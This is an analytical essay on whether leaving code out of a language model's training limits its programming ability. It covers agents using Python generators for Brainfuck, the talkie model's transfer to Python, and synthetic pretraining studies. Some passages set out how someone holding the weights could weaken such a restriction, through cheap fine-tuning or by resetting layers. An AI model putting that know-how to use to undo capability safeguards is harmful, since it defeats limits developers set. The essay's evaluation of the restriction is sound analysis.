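In the logs, Opus 4.6 wrote the first three Brainfuck programs by hand, including a five-character one that repeats its input. The fourth problem was to add two integers. Opus's first submission, 1,884 characters long, failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed.

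(The researchers say that Opus wrote the failed program by hand. A transcript they print, from a session with looser rules, has Opus starting with a simpler generator that also failed. In both accounts the final program has 24,500 characters.)

This is metaprogramming, and the Python program is called a generator. The following small generator is much simpler than the one Opus wrote, but it works on the same principle:

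```python
code = ""
here = 0

def emit(symbols):
    global code
    code += symbols

def go(cell):
    global here
    emit(">" * (cell - here) + "<" * (here - cell))
    here = cell

def add_into(source, target):
    go(source); emit("[-")
    go(target); emit("+")
    go(source); emit("]")

go(0); emit(",")
go(1); emit(",")
add_into(0, 1)
go(1); emit(".")
print(code)
```

It prints `,>,<[->+<]>.`, the adding program from earlier. The function `go` keeps track of the pointer and works out how many arrows are needed. If the second number had to go in cell 7 instead of cell 1, the programmer would only change the cell numbers, and `go` would adjust the arrows. Someone writing the program by hand would have to recount them, and one missing arrow can break everything after it.

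Opus built a small library of such functions, which could reserve cells, copy values, test conditions and store a number as separate decimal digits with a sign. The files stayed in place, so Opus could reuse the library for multiplication and later problems. GPT-5.4 xhigh wrote a library with a similar structure. Neither model was told to build one.

Writing the library takes effort, but each problem after that takes less. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems while producing about half as much text as Sonnet, including its reasoning.

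Generators probably also explain the results in Whitespace, which went from the worst language in March to the easiest in June. In March, models asked for Whitespace code often added visible characters, such as an English introduction, and the program failed. An agent can avoid this by writing a Python program that converts named commands into spaces, tabs and line breaks. Opus wrote an 84-line program like this before attempting its first Whitespace problem.

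### Writing the code by hand

To see how much the generators mattered, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra told Opus and GPT-5.4 to write the target language directly. They also tried restricting the generators to one mainstream language at a time. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| How the agent produced Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Python generator | 64 | 79 |
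| JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| By hand | 27 | 29 |

Both agents solved fewer than half as many problems without a generator, and they also did much worse in Befunge-98. The choice of mainstream language made little difference, except that Opus was somewhat weaker in Rust. The two agents were almost equal when writing by hand, so GPT-5.4's lead in Brainfuck seems to come mostly from building better generators.

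To stop agents from running generators, the researchers also took away the command line. This may have removed other useful tools, such as scripts that test a program on many inputs at once, and that loss could explain some of the drop.

The researchers say that generators matter less in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where solutions are often short enough to write directly. This is plausible for Shakespeare, but for Whitespace it conflicts with their appendix, where they say that a generator has to produce the programs because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt them.

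The scores for writing by hand are still impressive compared with those from March. Only 20 of the problems are Easy, so Opus must have solved at least seven harder ones by hand and GPT-5.4 at least nine, whereas no model solved any harder ones in March. The agents probably had not memorised Brainfuck solutions to all the harder problems they solved, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can rule this out, because neither company publishes its training data.

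The agents' results weaken but don't refute the claim that models can't reason beyond memorised patterns. When the agents did best, they were doing much of their reasoning in Python, where they have the most patterns to draw on. Public code also includes programs that generate Brainfuck, and the agents may have learned the idea from them. But they still had to choose the method, build it and find their mistakes.

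### Advice and helper code

Three of the weaker agents received written advice based on Opus's session, to test whether they had failed because they never thought of writing a generator. The advice was to write Python that generates the target language, store numbers as decimal digits, and fix the generator rather than its output when something went wrong. In another condition, they also received working helper code.

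| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |

Advice made almost no difference, while helper code let Sonnet match Opus in Brainfuck. The code contained general functions for tasks such as copying cells and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use these functions but not write them reliably, while Haiku couldn't use them at all.

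The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The helper code for that language was a simulator, which runs Befunge-98 code so that the agent can check it. It had no functions for generating code, and the agents already had an interpreter, yet GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 problems to solving 64. Perhaps it learned how the language works by reading the simulator's source code, which spells out what each command does, but the experiment doesn't test this.

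### Why the scores rose

The best score rose from 11% for the prompted models in the March study to almost 100% for the agents in the June study. Some of the rise is probably progress, but the tests also changed. The later agents could run code without limit, save tools between problems and submit three times. A high average was also easier to reach because the June study left out Unlambda, where no model had solved more than one problem.

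The June test was stricter in one respect. Its agents never saw the hidden tests, whereas the March models, when revising their programs, saw the inputs and expected outputs of the tests that decided their score.

The March study also included two agents, which offer a closer comparison. Sharma and Chopra gave OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.5) direct access to an interpreter. Codex solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Claude Code solved 10, so an interpreter alone was not enough for a high score in March. In June, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 64. We can't tell how much of the rise came from the newer model, because the March paper describes its agent set-up only briefly.

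The revised version of the March paper gives scores for GPT-5.4 xhigh without agent tools, which would allow an even better comparison if they weren't doubtful. The model's best result without tools is 11% in Befunge-98, against 100% as an agent. However, the revision replaces three of the original models with newer ones, yet the best score for each of the five models in each of the five languages is exactly the same as before. Three new models are very unlikely to match three old ones in every case.

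Both studies may have tested the same model under different names. The June settings list Kimi K2.5 under the identifier `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of the March model. If the identifier is right, agent tools raised Kimi's score on the 320 problems in the four shared languages from at most 3 to 36 (11%). Most of the gain was in Whitespace, where it solved 25. In that case, the tools helped a weak model somewhat, but most of the difference between 11% and nearly 100% came from stronger models making better use of them.

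### Without a familiar language to start from

The best agents used Python, JavaScript or Rust to produce their Brainfuck programs. A model trained only on an invented formalism would know none of these languages, so the results for Opus and GPT-5.4 writing Brainfuck by hand would be a better guide to its performance than their full scores. Even the by-hand results would probably be too optimistic, because both models had learned to program from a huge amount of ordinary code.

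The restriction, however, is about a model going from the unfamiliar formalism to Python, which might be easier in some ways. The generators were useful because Brainfuck makes the programmer keep track of every cell, and Python does this bookkeeping automatically. But the model would still have to learn Python's libraries, which, unlike Brainfuck's eight commands, would not fit in a prompt.

A restricted model could also use metaprogramming in the other direction, by writing a program in its own formalism that prints Python. It would need a Python snippet for each basic operation, just as `add_into` contains the Brainfuck for adding. This could carry over calculations and algorithms, much as a compiler does, but not knowledge of Python's libraries.

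The model might not have to build this bridge itself. Sonnet failed to build good Brainfuck tools but did very well with tools from stronger agents. Someone could similarly ask an ordinary model to write helper code for a restricted one. A developer who tested the restricted model with only a Python manual and an interpreter might greatly underestimate what it could do with outside help. Haiku's results suggest that such help would do little for a weak model, but a developer would want a restricted model to be strong enough for useful work.

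## A language model trained on no code: talkie

The models in the earlier experiments could all program in some language before anyone tested them in another, but talkie could not. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Nobody had invented a programming language by then, so this text should contain no code.

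Talkie is therefore close to the no-code baseline needed to test the restriction. Experiments on it measure transfer from English prose to Python, which is neither the usual direction nor the one the restriction depends on. But a model that had seen only an invented formalism would probably learn Python at least as easily as one that had never seen code, unless habits from the formalism interfered. If talkie can learn Python with little training, the restriction may not offer much protection.

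Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using the same design and amount of computing as for talkie. Talkie did nearly as well as the twin on language understanding and numeracy but much worse on knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap between the models shrank by about half.

The two models differ in more than their exposure to code. The twin's training data included text about computers, websites and software, while talkie's came from old pages and was full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

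Talkie is also weak by current standards. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 50% on multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense and 56% on easy school science questions. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019, scored 49% and 51%, and a modern Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 66% and 77%. Talkie's general weakness, rather than the lack of code in its training, may explain some of its trouble with Python.

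### Learning Python from the prompt

Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of vintage and web models, trained with increasing amounts of compute, on the short Python problems in HumanEval. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models did far worse than the web models, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Even the best web model can't have solved much more than a quarter of the problems, because the plot of pass@100 scores ends at 25%.

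All of the vintage models' correct answers were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a function in the prompt. The most interesting one involves a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f" and "x" wraps around to "c". The prompt contained the encoding function, which applies this expression to each letter:

```python
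chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
```

Here `ord` turns a letter into its code number, `chr` turns a code number back into a letter, and `%` gives the remainder after division. Talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the expression and changed `+ 5` to `- 5`, which is correct:

| Step | Encoding "x" | Decoding "c" |
|---|---|---|
| Code number of the letter | 120 | 99 |
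| Add or subtract 5 | 125 | 94 |
| Subtract 97, the code for "a" | 28 | −3 |
| Remainder after dividing by 26 | 2 | 23 |
| Add 97 | 99 | 120 |
| Resulting letter | c | x |

Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that talkie understands inverse functions. It may well, since people wrote about ciphers long before 1931, and the idea that decoding undoes encoding doesn't depend on any programming language. If so, the most general part of coding skill transferred from prose.

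But the evidence is weak, because talkie had 100 attempts. A model that copied the expression and flipped one of its three plus or minus signs at random would be right a third of the time. Knowing how many of the 100 attempts were correct would help, but the researchers don't report it.

Talkie's one-character change also depended on a lucky detail of Python, the way `%` handles negative numbers. When the program decodes "c", the subtraction gives −3, which `%` turns into 23. In C or Java the remainder would be −3, and the same change would produce wrong answers for the letters "a" to "e". Talkie could hardly have learned Python's rule unless one of the examples happened to show it.

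In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, Sloan (2026) points out that a smart person from the 1930s could learn to program in Python, and concludes that talkie can't, "not really". That fairly describes talkie's performance on this test, but talkie had only a few examples in a prompt, whereas a person would have months to study and practise.

A larger vintage model would show whether the slow improvement continues. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at about the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, and they estimated they could collect enough old text for a model at the level of the original ChatGPT. In September, their project page still listed the GPT-3-level model as a plan and included only the coding results from April.

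### Training on 100,000 repair sessions

Ricardo Olmedo, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried to teach talkie to program by fine-tuning it. Olmedo fine-tuned talkie's twin in the same way and published the two models as *talkie-1930-coder* and *talkie-web-coder*.

Each model was trained on 100,000 recorded sessions of an AI agent repairing software. In these sessions, the agent reads files, runs commands, edits the code and checks whether the repair works. The models learned to predict what the agent would write next, but not how the computer would reply.

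Olmedo then gave both models 446 real repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and ran the whole test several times because the models' outputs are partly random.

| Pretraining text | Tasks solved in each run | Average | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English from before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 20 | 4.48% ± 0.69 |
| Modern web pages | 31, 23, 23 | 25.7 | 5.75% ± 1.04 |

The pretraining data for talkie should have contained no code, but after further training on a dataset that was tiny by comparison, the model fixed about 20 real bugs. It solved more than three-quarters as many tasks as its twin. Fixing a bug in a real project is much harder than writing the one-line programs talkie had managed before, although the easiest repairs may also change only a line or two.

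The twin's 1.3-point lead over talkie could be chance, since the standard error of that gap is about 0.7 points. The ± figures match the standard deviation between runs, which is roughly how far a single run tends to fall from the average. The averages themselves are less uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.3 points for talkie and 0.6 for the twin.

We can also check this by shuffling the runs between the two models. There are 56 ways to pick three of the eight runs, and six of them total at least 77, the twin's score. If the two models were equally good, the twin would do this well about 11% of the time. Its lead comes entirely from the run that solved 31 tasks, since its other two runs only equalled talkie's best.

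These calculations account only for the randomness between runs. Olmedo published one fine-tuned copy of each model, and a second round of training might give somewhat different scores. The choice of tasks also matters, because a model that solves about 20 of 446 tasks could easily solve four or five more or fewer on another set of the same size. The results are consistent with no difference between the models, but also with the twin being 50% better than talkie.

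### Why both scores are so low

Neither model is useful for repairing software. Models that saw a lot of code in pretraining do much better after similar fine-tuning. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) trained two small Qwen 3 models on 400,000 repair sessions. On SWE-bench Verified, the 1.7-billion-parameter model then scored 18.6% and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.8%. Before this training, the larger model was a modern chat model that scored 4.0%, about the same as talkie after fine-tuning.

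The comparison with a model of similar size is even less favorable to talkie. In LogicStar's *SWE-Star* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on 250,000 sessions and reached 49.8% on a single attempt, about eleven times talkie's score.

The difference can't all be attributed to code in pretraining, because the Qwen models also trained on far more text of every kind and had 2.5 to 4 times as many repair sessions. But these differences don't explain why the web twin did so badly too. The simplest explanation is that it hadn't read much code either.

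Levine and colleagues mention that the twin's web data includes code, but they don't say how much. FineWeb consists of web pages, not software repositories, so its code is probably mostly snippets from tutorials and forums. The web models' low HumanEval scores also suggest this. For comparison, the 13-billion-parameter model that Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained on Python alone had a pass@100 of 77% on a different set of basic Python problems.

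Suppose 1% of the twin's pretraining data was code. It would have been trained on 2.6 billion tokens of code before fine-tuning, perhaps twice as much as the repair sessions contain. In that case, Olmedo's fine-tuning would have supplied a third of the twin's code and repair sessions combined. We shouldn't expect a big difference between two models whose training in programming is so similar.

Olmedo therefore compares a model pretrained on no code with one pretrained on perhaps a little. The comparison suggests that a little code in pretraining gives a model only a small advantage, or none, once both models have trained on many repair sessions. It is much weaker evidence about the advantage of pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of code, which the Qwen results suggest is large.

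The test is also too hard to show differences between models that code poorly. Two models that each solve about 5% of the tasks might differ a lot on easier work, such as writing short functions. Testing Olmedo's fine-tuned models on HumanEval could show whether the wide gap that Levine and colleagues found between vintage and web models has closed.

### What it costs to add code later

Olmedo doesn't give the number of tokens in the 100,000 sessions, but the maximum length in training was 65,536 tokens. The sessions therefore contributed at most about 6.6 billion tokens, or 2.5% of talkie's 260 billion pretraining tokens.

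The true share is probably much lower. Olmedo's earlier set of 400,000 similar sessions had about 5.5 billion tokens, which works out to 1.4 billion for 100,000 sessions, or about 0.5% of talkie's pretraining. The training run itself gives a similar figure. It took 2,016 steps on eight graphics processors, and if each processor handled one full-length sequence per step, the total was 1.1 billion tokens. (Olmedo doesn't state the batch size, so this is only a check.)

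Anyone with the weights of a model like talkie, which was trained on no code, could therefore teach it to make a few successful repairs with only a public dataset and a single machine with eight processors. The recorded sessions must come from a stronger coding model, but Olmedo has already published a large set that a Qwen model generated.

Making talkie a good programmer would take further training, and nobody has measured how much. The most useful experiment would be to train copies of talkie on increasing amounts of Python, from a billion tokens to a hundred billion, and see when they catch up with a model trained on code from the start. If catching up took nearly as much Python as ordinary pretraining uses, leaving code out would be a real obstacle for someone with little computing power.

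To assess the restriction, the comparison should include a third model, trained on the same historical English text plus a large amount of code in an invented formalism. Even if that model learned no faster than talkie, it could still learn as much as talkie did from half a percent of extra data.

Giagnorio and colleagues offer a hint about how much an existing skill can reduce the training a model needs. They taught a Qwen model a fair amount of MoonBit with about a hundredth of the tokens estimated for Olmedo's sessions. Writing short MoonBit functions is much easier than repairing real projects, but the Qwen model also already knew how to program. A restricted model would too, in its own formalism, so talkie may be a poor guide to how slowly such a model would learn.

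### Text that got past the date filter

Talkie saw some modern text, although these comparisons assume it saw none. Asked about the US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three New Deal laws, two with the wrong year. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. They add that the larger model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

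This happened even though the researchers had filtered the documents with a program that looks for words and phrases too modern for a document's supposed date. Some documents have the wrong date in the catalogue, and some old books have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that newer AI systems transcribe old pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts.

Luo and colleagues measured how much talkie knows about later events. They described historical events to the model and asked what each one was and when it took place. Another AI model judged the answers by two standards. The strict one required the correct year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, and the relaxed one didn't require the year.

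| Talkie's chat version | Events up to 1930 | Events after 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 719 | 1,025 |
| Correct, strict standard | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Correct, relaxed standard | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The 0.9% amounts to roughly nine events, and talkie may have guessed some of them from the descriptions. But talkie said something correct about only half of the earlier events, most of which its training text probably covers, so a wrong answer about a later event doesn't prove that talkie never read about it. In an earlier run by Luo and colleagues, talkie also correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933.

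The base version, which Olmedo fine-tuned, did even worse on earlier events, scoring 2.9% by the strict standard. It scored 0.3% on later events by the relaxed standard, but this is weak evidence of what was in its training text because the model is so bad at answering questions.

Luo and colleagues traced one cause of leakage in TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff. Most of its text comes from Harvard Library books, and the catalogue may give the year a journal or other series began instead of the year a volume came out. The US House of Representatives has published its journal since 1789, so a volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964 could pass the filter. An early version of TypewriterLM described that law correctly. Levine and colleagues drew on the same collection for talkie, so its data may have the same problem.

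Neither team reports looking for leaked code. Python first appeared in 1991, so any Python in talkie's pretraining would have to come from documents written at least 60 years after the cutoff. A long-running scientific journal could contain some. There probably isn't much, since the vintage models solved only trivial Python problems even with examples in the prompt. A few programs would also have little effect compared with 100,000 repair sessions.

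The leakage is more of a warning for anyone who wants to apply the restriction. A date is about the simplest rule a filter can use, and modern text still got through. A developer who wanted to keep ordinary code out of a modern corpus couldn't rely on dates, and would face much the same problem as one trying to filter out dangerous knowledge. The developer could check for leakage as Luo and colleagues did, by asking the model about Python functions whose names and behaviour it couldn't guess. But the check would be informative only if the model could answer similar questions about its own formalism, since a model that answered nothing correctly would appear to have no leakage.

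## Pretraining on invented formal systems before real code

Several experiments train a model on an invented formal system first and real code afterwards, the order the restriction depends on. Most of these systems are far simpler than a programming language. They include strings of brackets, lists to sort, and grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. The researchers mainly want to make pretraining more efficient, so they add a little artificial data at the start and check whether the model then needs less real text or code.

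These studies measure three different outcomes: whether a model learns code faster, whether it ends up predicting code better, and whether it writes programs that work. Most of them found faster learning or better prediction. There is much less evidence on working programs, which are what someone trying to undo a restriction would want.

### Brackets, stacks and lists

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, use what they call procedural data, meaning sequences that a simple algorithm produces. In these examples, the arrow marks where the model's answer begins:

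| Type | Example | The model has to |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | `( [ { } ] )` | Close the brackets in the right order |
| Stack | `1 2 3 P → 2 1` | List what is left on a pile |
| Set | `1 2 2 → 1 2` | Remove repeats |
| Union | `1 2 + 2 3 → 1 2 3` | Combine two lists without repeats |
| Sort | `3 1 2 → 1 2 3` | Put the numbers in order |

In the bracket example, only `}` can close a bracket after `( [ {`, so the model has to track which bracket was opened last. In the stack example, 1, 2 and 3 go onto a pile in that order, and `P` removes the top number, 3, so the answer is `2 1`, read from the top down. Real programs also have nested brackets, and computers use a stack to keep track of which function called which.

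In the first stage of the experiment, a new model learns to predict procedural data. In the second, it goes through ordinary pretraining on text or code. Between the stages, the researchers reset the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol, to random values. The other weights carry over and continue to change. A comparison model skips the first stage.

Because of the reset, the model starts on Python with no knowledge of its symbols. It can't have a jumpstart (some skill in Python before training on it), but it may still learn faster. Real languages all share some keywords and names, so Baltaji and colleagues left open how much transfer would remain without any overlap. This experiment has none, so if the model still learns faster, strange notation alone can't prevent transfer.

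Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on very small models and simple puzzles. In one puzzle, the model sees 30 pairs of symbols and must give the partner of one symbol. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy from 11% to 98%. Shuffling the symbols within each training sequence removed the benefit, so the model had learned from the structure of the sequences, not just their symbols. Some procedural data did harm, such as unions, which lowered sorting accuracy from 83% to 17%.

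### How much real code the artificial data replaced

For the larger tests on real data, the researchers used Set, Union and Sort sequences instead of brackets. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on about a billion tokens from CodeParrot, a public collection of Python files. Starting with 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, about 0.2% of the total, lowered the validation loss. For English and mathematics, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 0.1%.

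They also found that, after the procedural stage, the model needed 67% as much Python, 55% as much English or 86% as much mathematics to reach the comparison model's loss. By Hernandez and colleagues' measure of effective data transferred, the procedural stage replaced about 330 million tokens of Python, or roughly 150 for each procedural token. Adding more procedural data didn't always increase the gain.

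The gain was smaller in a larger model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and 10.5 billion tokens of code available. It needed 75% as much Python after 82 million tokens of procedural data. The results can also be stated as perplexity, which is another way to express the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Perplexities depend on how a study splits code into tokens, so they aren't comparable across studies. Procedural data lowered perplexity from 4.97 to 4.62 (7%) in a 350-million-parameter model, but only from 3.45 to 3.36 (less than 3%) in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The larger model also trained on more than twice as much code, so either its size or the extra code could explain the smaller gain.

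A saving of a quarter to a third would not make much difference to someone teaching Python to a restricted model. But such a model would have read and written billions of tokens of programs with variables, functions and algorithms, and more might carry over from that than from a few million tokens of short lists.

However, the comparison models in this experiment had no earlier training. In a test of the restriction, the no-code model would already have been trained on a great deal of English, and might have learned from it whatever it could learn from sorting lists. If so, the saving would be smaller.

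Procedural data does not always help, even with Python. Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, trained tiny models with 690,000 parameters on data from Jiang and colleagues' generators. The procedural data made the model worse on CodeParrot, where perplexity rose from 3.20 to 3.39, but better on CodeSearchNet, a collection of Python functions, where it fell from 5.51 to 4.77. One possible reason for the CodeParrot result is that these models trained for 60,000 steps on procedural data and only 10,000 on code. Jiang and colleagues used at most 2,500 procedural steps and found that the best number varied with the task.

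Gu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly rewrite a program that generates artificial data, keeping the versions that most helped a small model learn a particular dataset. The resulting data beat every other kind of artificial data they tried, but on CodeParrot it only matched training without artificial data. Its advantage also shrank from 0.78–1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps of training on real data to 0.06–0.14 after 20,000, which suggests that it speeds up early learning more than it improves the final model.

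Generators that Claude had tuned to help with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, worked about as well on English and Python as generators tuned on those datasets. So the models probably learned something very general, such as how to follow nesting or keep track of changing values, rather than something specific to programming.

### Grids of changing cells

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses richer artificial data, generated by neural cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time, following a rule based on each cell's own state and the states of its neighbours. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either alive or dead. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network.

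Lee and colleagues gave these networks random weights, so each sequence of grids followed a different rule. The grids were 12 cells by 12, and each cell had one of ten states. The model couldn't memorise the rules because they kept changing, so it had to work out each one from the earlier grids to predict what came next.

After 164 million tokens of this, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters went through ordinary pretraining on web text, mathematics or code. In the main results, they predicted the real data up to 6% better (measured by perplexity) and learned up to 1.6 times as fast. One of the smallest models improved by 8.6% on web text.

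The researchers also compared the automata with other kinds of data for the first stage. These are the results for a model with 1.6 billion parameters that then trained on 13 billion tokens of Python:

| First stage | Perplexity on Python |
|---|---|
| None | 1.92 |
| English web pages (C4) | 1.89 |
| Educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.89 |
| Nested brackets | 1.85 |
| Cellular automata | 1.84 |

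The first stage was equally long in each case, so an invented system can prepare a model for Python better than the same amount of English does. However, 164 million tokens is a tiny amount of English. We can't tell from the table whether brackets or automata would still help a model already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of English.

The automata that helped most with code were of medium complexity. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far the compression program gzip could shrink the data. Their Python files shrank to 32% of their original size, and the automata that helped most with Python shrank to 30–40%. Web text shrinks less, and the automata that helped most with it were also harder to compress. If this pattern holds more widely, an invented programming language about as compressible as Python could be better preparation for Python than brackets or random grids.

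### Larger models and longer training

A head start could disappear with longer training. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this with models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of real data. For the invented formal system, they mostly used brackets that can cross, as in `( [ ) ]`. They scored the models on ten tests of reading, science and common sense.

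The gains lasted through 100 billion tokens of training, when the average score with 3 billion parameters was still 1.2 to 1.6 points higher, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, the model first trained on artificial data scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the comparison model did after 84 billion, so it needed at least a quarter fewer tokens to reach the same score. With 7 billion parameters, the gain averaged 0.6 points. It may be smaller partly because that model had trained on less data for its size.

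Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that training on brackets teaches a model to find and reuse information from far back in the text. Across all twelve combinations of model size and dataset, bracket training improved the model's ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text, and in seven the improvement was stable. They found little support for the earlier idea that brackets teach models something about grammar, which was based on the fact that sentences also have nested parts. Bracket training gave a stable improvement in recognising grammatical sentences in only one of the twelve combinations.

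Code also requires a model to look back at earlier text, since a function may use a variable defined hundreds of lines before. But so does ordinary English, and a model trained without code would learn to look back from that. The gains from the artificial data survived 100 billion tokens of mostly English text, so English evidently doesn't make that data redundant very quickly, though frontier models are trained on far more text than that.

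Training on Set data, which had helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that removing repeats only requires the model to remember which symbols it has seen, not where they were. The amount of training may also matter. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens of artificial data, hundreds of times more than the amount that worked best for Jiang and colleagues, who found that too much training on Set data made it less useful.

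None of the ten tests involved writing code, so we can learn little about programming from this study. When the researchers removed the web text and left only code and mathematics, the gain fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. The tests were in English, which was scarce in these models' training data, so the drop doesn't show that brackets fail to help a model learn from code. Jiang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured prediction of code directly, and both found gains with training on code alone. The largest models they trained on code had 1.3 and 1.6 billion parameters, so we don't know whether those gains also occur at 7 billion.

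### Where the transferred structure lies

Language models alternate between attention layers, which bring information forward from earlier positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Researchers think the feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

Jiang and colleagues kept either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers from the procedural stage, reset the other kind to random values, and compared the results with keeping the whole model. Keeping only the attention layers worked best for Java code without comments, and keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best for English. Keeping the whole model worked best for CodeParrot, which contains comments and documentation as well as code.

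Lee and colleagues ran the reverse test, resetting one kind of layer at a time after the automata stage. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most on both web text and Python. Keeping the feed-forward layers made hardly any difference on Python. Both studies therefore suggest that most of what helps with code is in the attention layers, which fits the finding that models learn to look back at earlier parts of a sequence.

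Lee and colleagues also looked for induction heads, parts of an attention layer that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If `total_` was followed by `price` earlier in a program, an induction head attends to that `price` when `total_` appears again. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many induction heads as untrained models. This shows that training on automata can produce induction heads, but not that it produces more of them than training on English or code would.

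The gains depend on more than the sizes of the weights. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement, the benefit disappeared on most of the small puzzles. Lee and colleagues likewise found that copying only simple statistics of the trained weights gave almost no gain on web text.

Some of what a model learns in the first stage can interfere with later learning. In one small puzzle test, a model first trained to copy sequences scored 19% when the researchers kept all its layers and 99% when they kept only the attention layers. Someone with a model's weights could therefore weaken a restriction that relies on habits from the formalism interfering with Python, by resetting the layers that cause the interference and keeping the rest. This would do more damage to a real restricted model, because its feed-forward layers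 would also hold most of its knowledge about the world.

### Few working programs

A model can become better at predicting code without becoming much better at writing it. It might learn to match brackets and reuse variable names, which appear everywhere in code, and still choose the wrong algorithm.

Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of their 124-million-parameter model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with three solved examples in the prompt. The version first trained on procedural data solved a few problems, while the comparison version solved none, even with 80 attempts at each. This is the clearest sign that training on an invented system can help a model write working programs, but even the better model was very weak at programming.

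Lee and colleagues tested larger models, which had trained on 13 billion tokens of Python. These are the percentages of problems they solved:

| Test | No first stage | Nested brackets | Cellular automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| HumanEval, pass@32 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 1.5 | not tested | 2.2 |
| MBPP, pass@32 | 17.0 | not tested | 21.5 |

On HumanEval, neither invented system gave a statistically significant gain over the model with no first stage. The gain on MBPP was larger, at 4.6 points for pass@32, but the automata models' scores had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs.

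These models are too weak to settle the question, because they can barely write easy programs and so would not show an effect on difficult ones. The largest Python-only model that Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained was given 16 times as much Python and did far better on similar problems. There is also little reason to expect a large effect, because training on brackets and grids doesn't teach a model to turn a request into a plan or to find a bug, while a restricted model would have been trained to do both.

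### A new language for every sequence

The models in the tests on real text and code described so far had all trained on real data first. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) tests a model that skipped that stage. Its Prior-Fitted Language Model has 300 million parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens of synthetic "languages", with a new language for every sequence. The training data included no real text or code, whereas talkie's included English.

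Each language is the output of a small random machine with 8 to 32 parts, each holding a number between −1 and 1. At every step, most parts update their numbers using a random formula, the numbers in a few other parts and a little noise. Others update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates patterns over longer distances. The machine then turns eight of the numbers into ones and zeros, depending on which half of the range each is in, and outputs them as one byte, and the model is given only these bytes.

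To predict the next byte, the model has to work out what kind of language it is looking at. The best possible prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

p(next | past) = ∫ p(next | past, ℓ) · p(ℓ | past) dℓ

p(ℓ | past) ∝ π(ℓ) · p(past | ℓ)

Here ℓ is a possible language, and π(ℓ) is the probability that the generator produces it. The first line averages the predictions of all possible languages, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The second line calculates how likely each language is, which starts from π(ℓ) and is updated according to how well the language fits the bytes so far.

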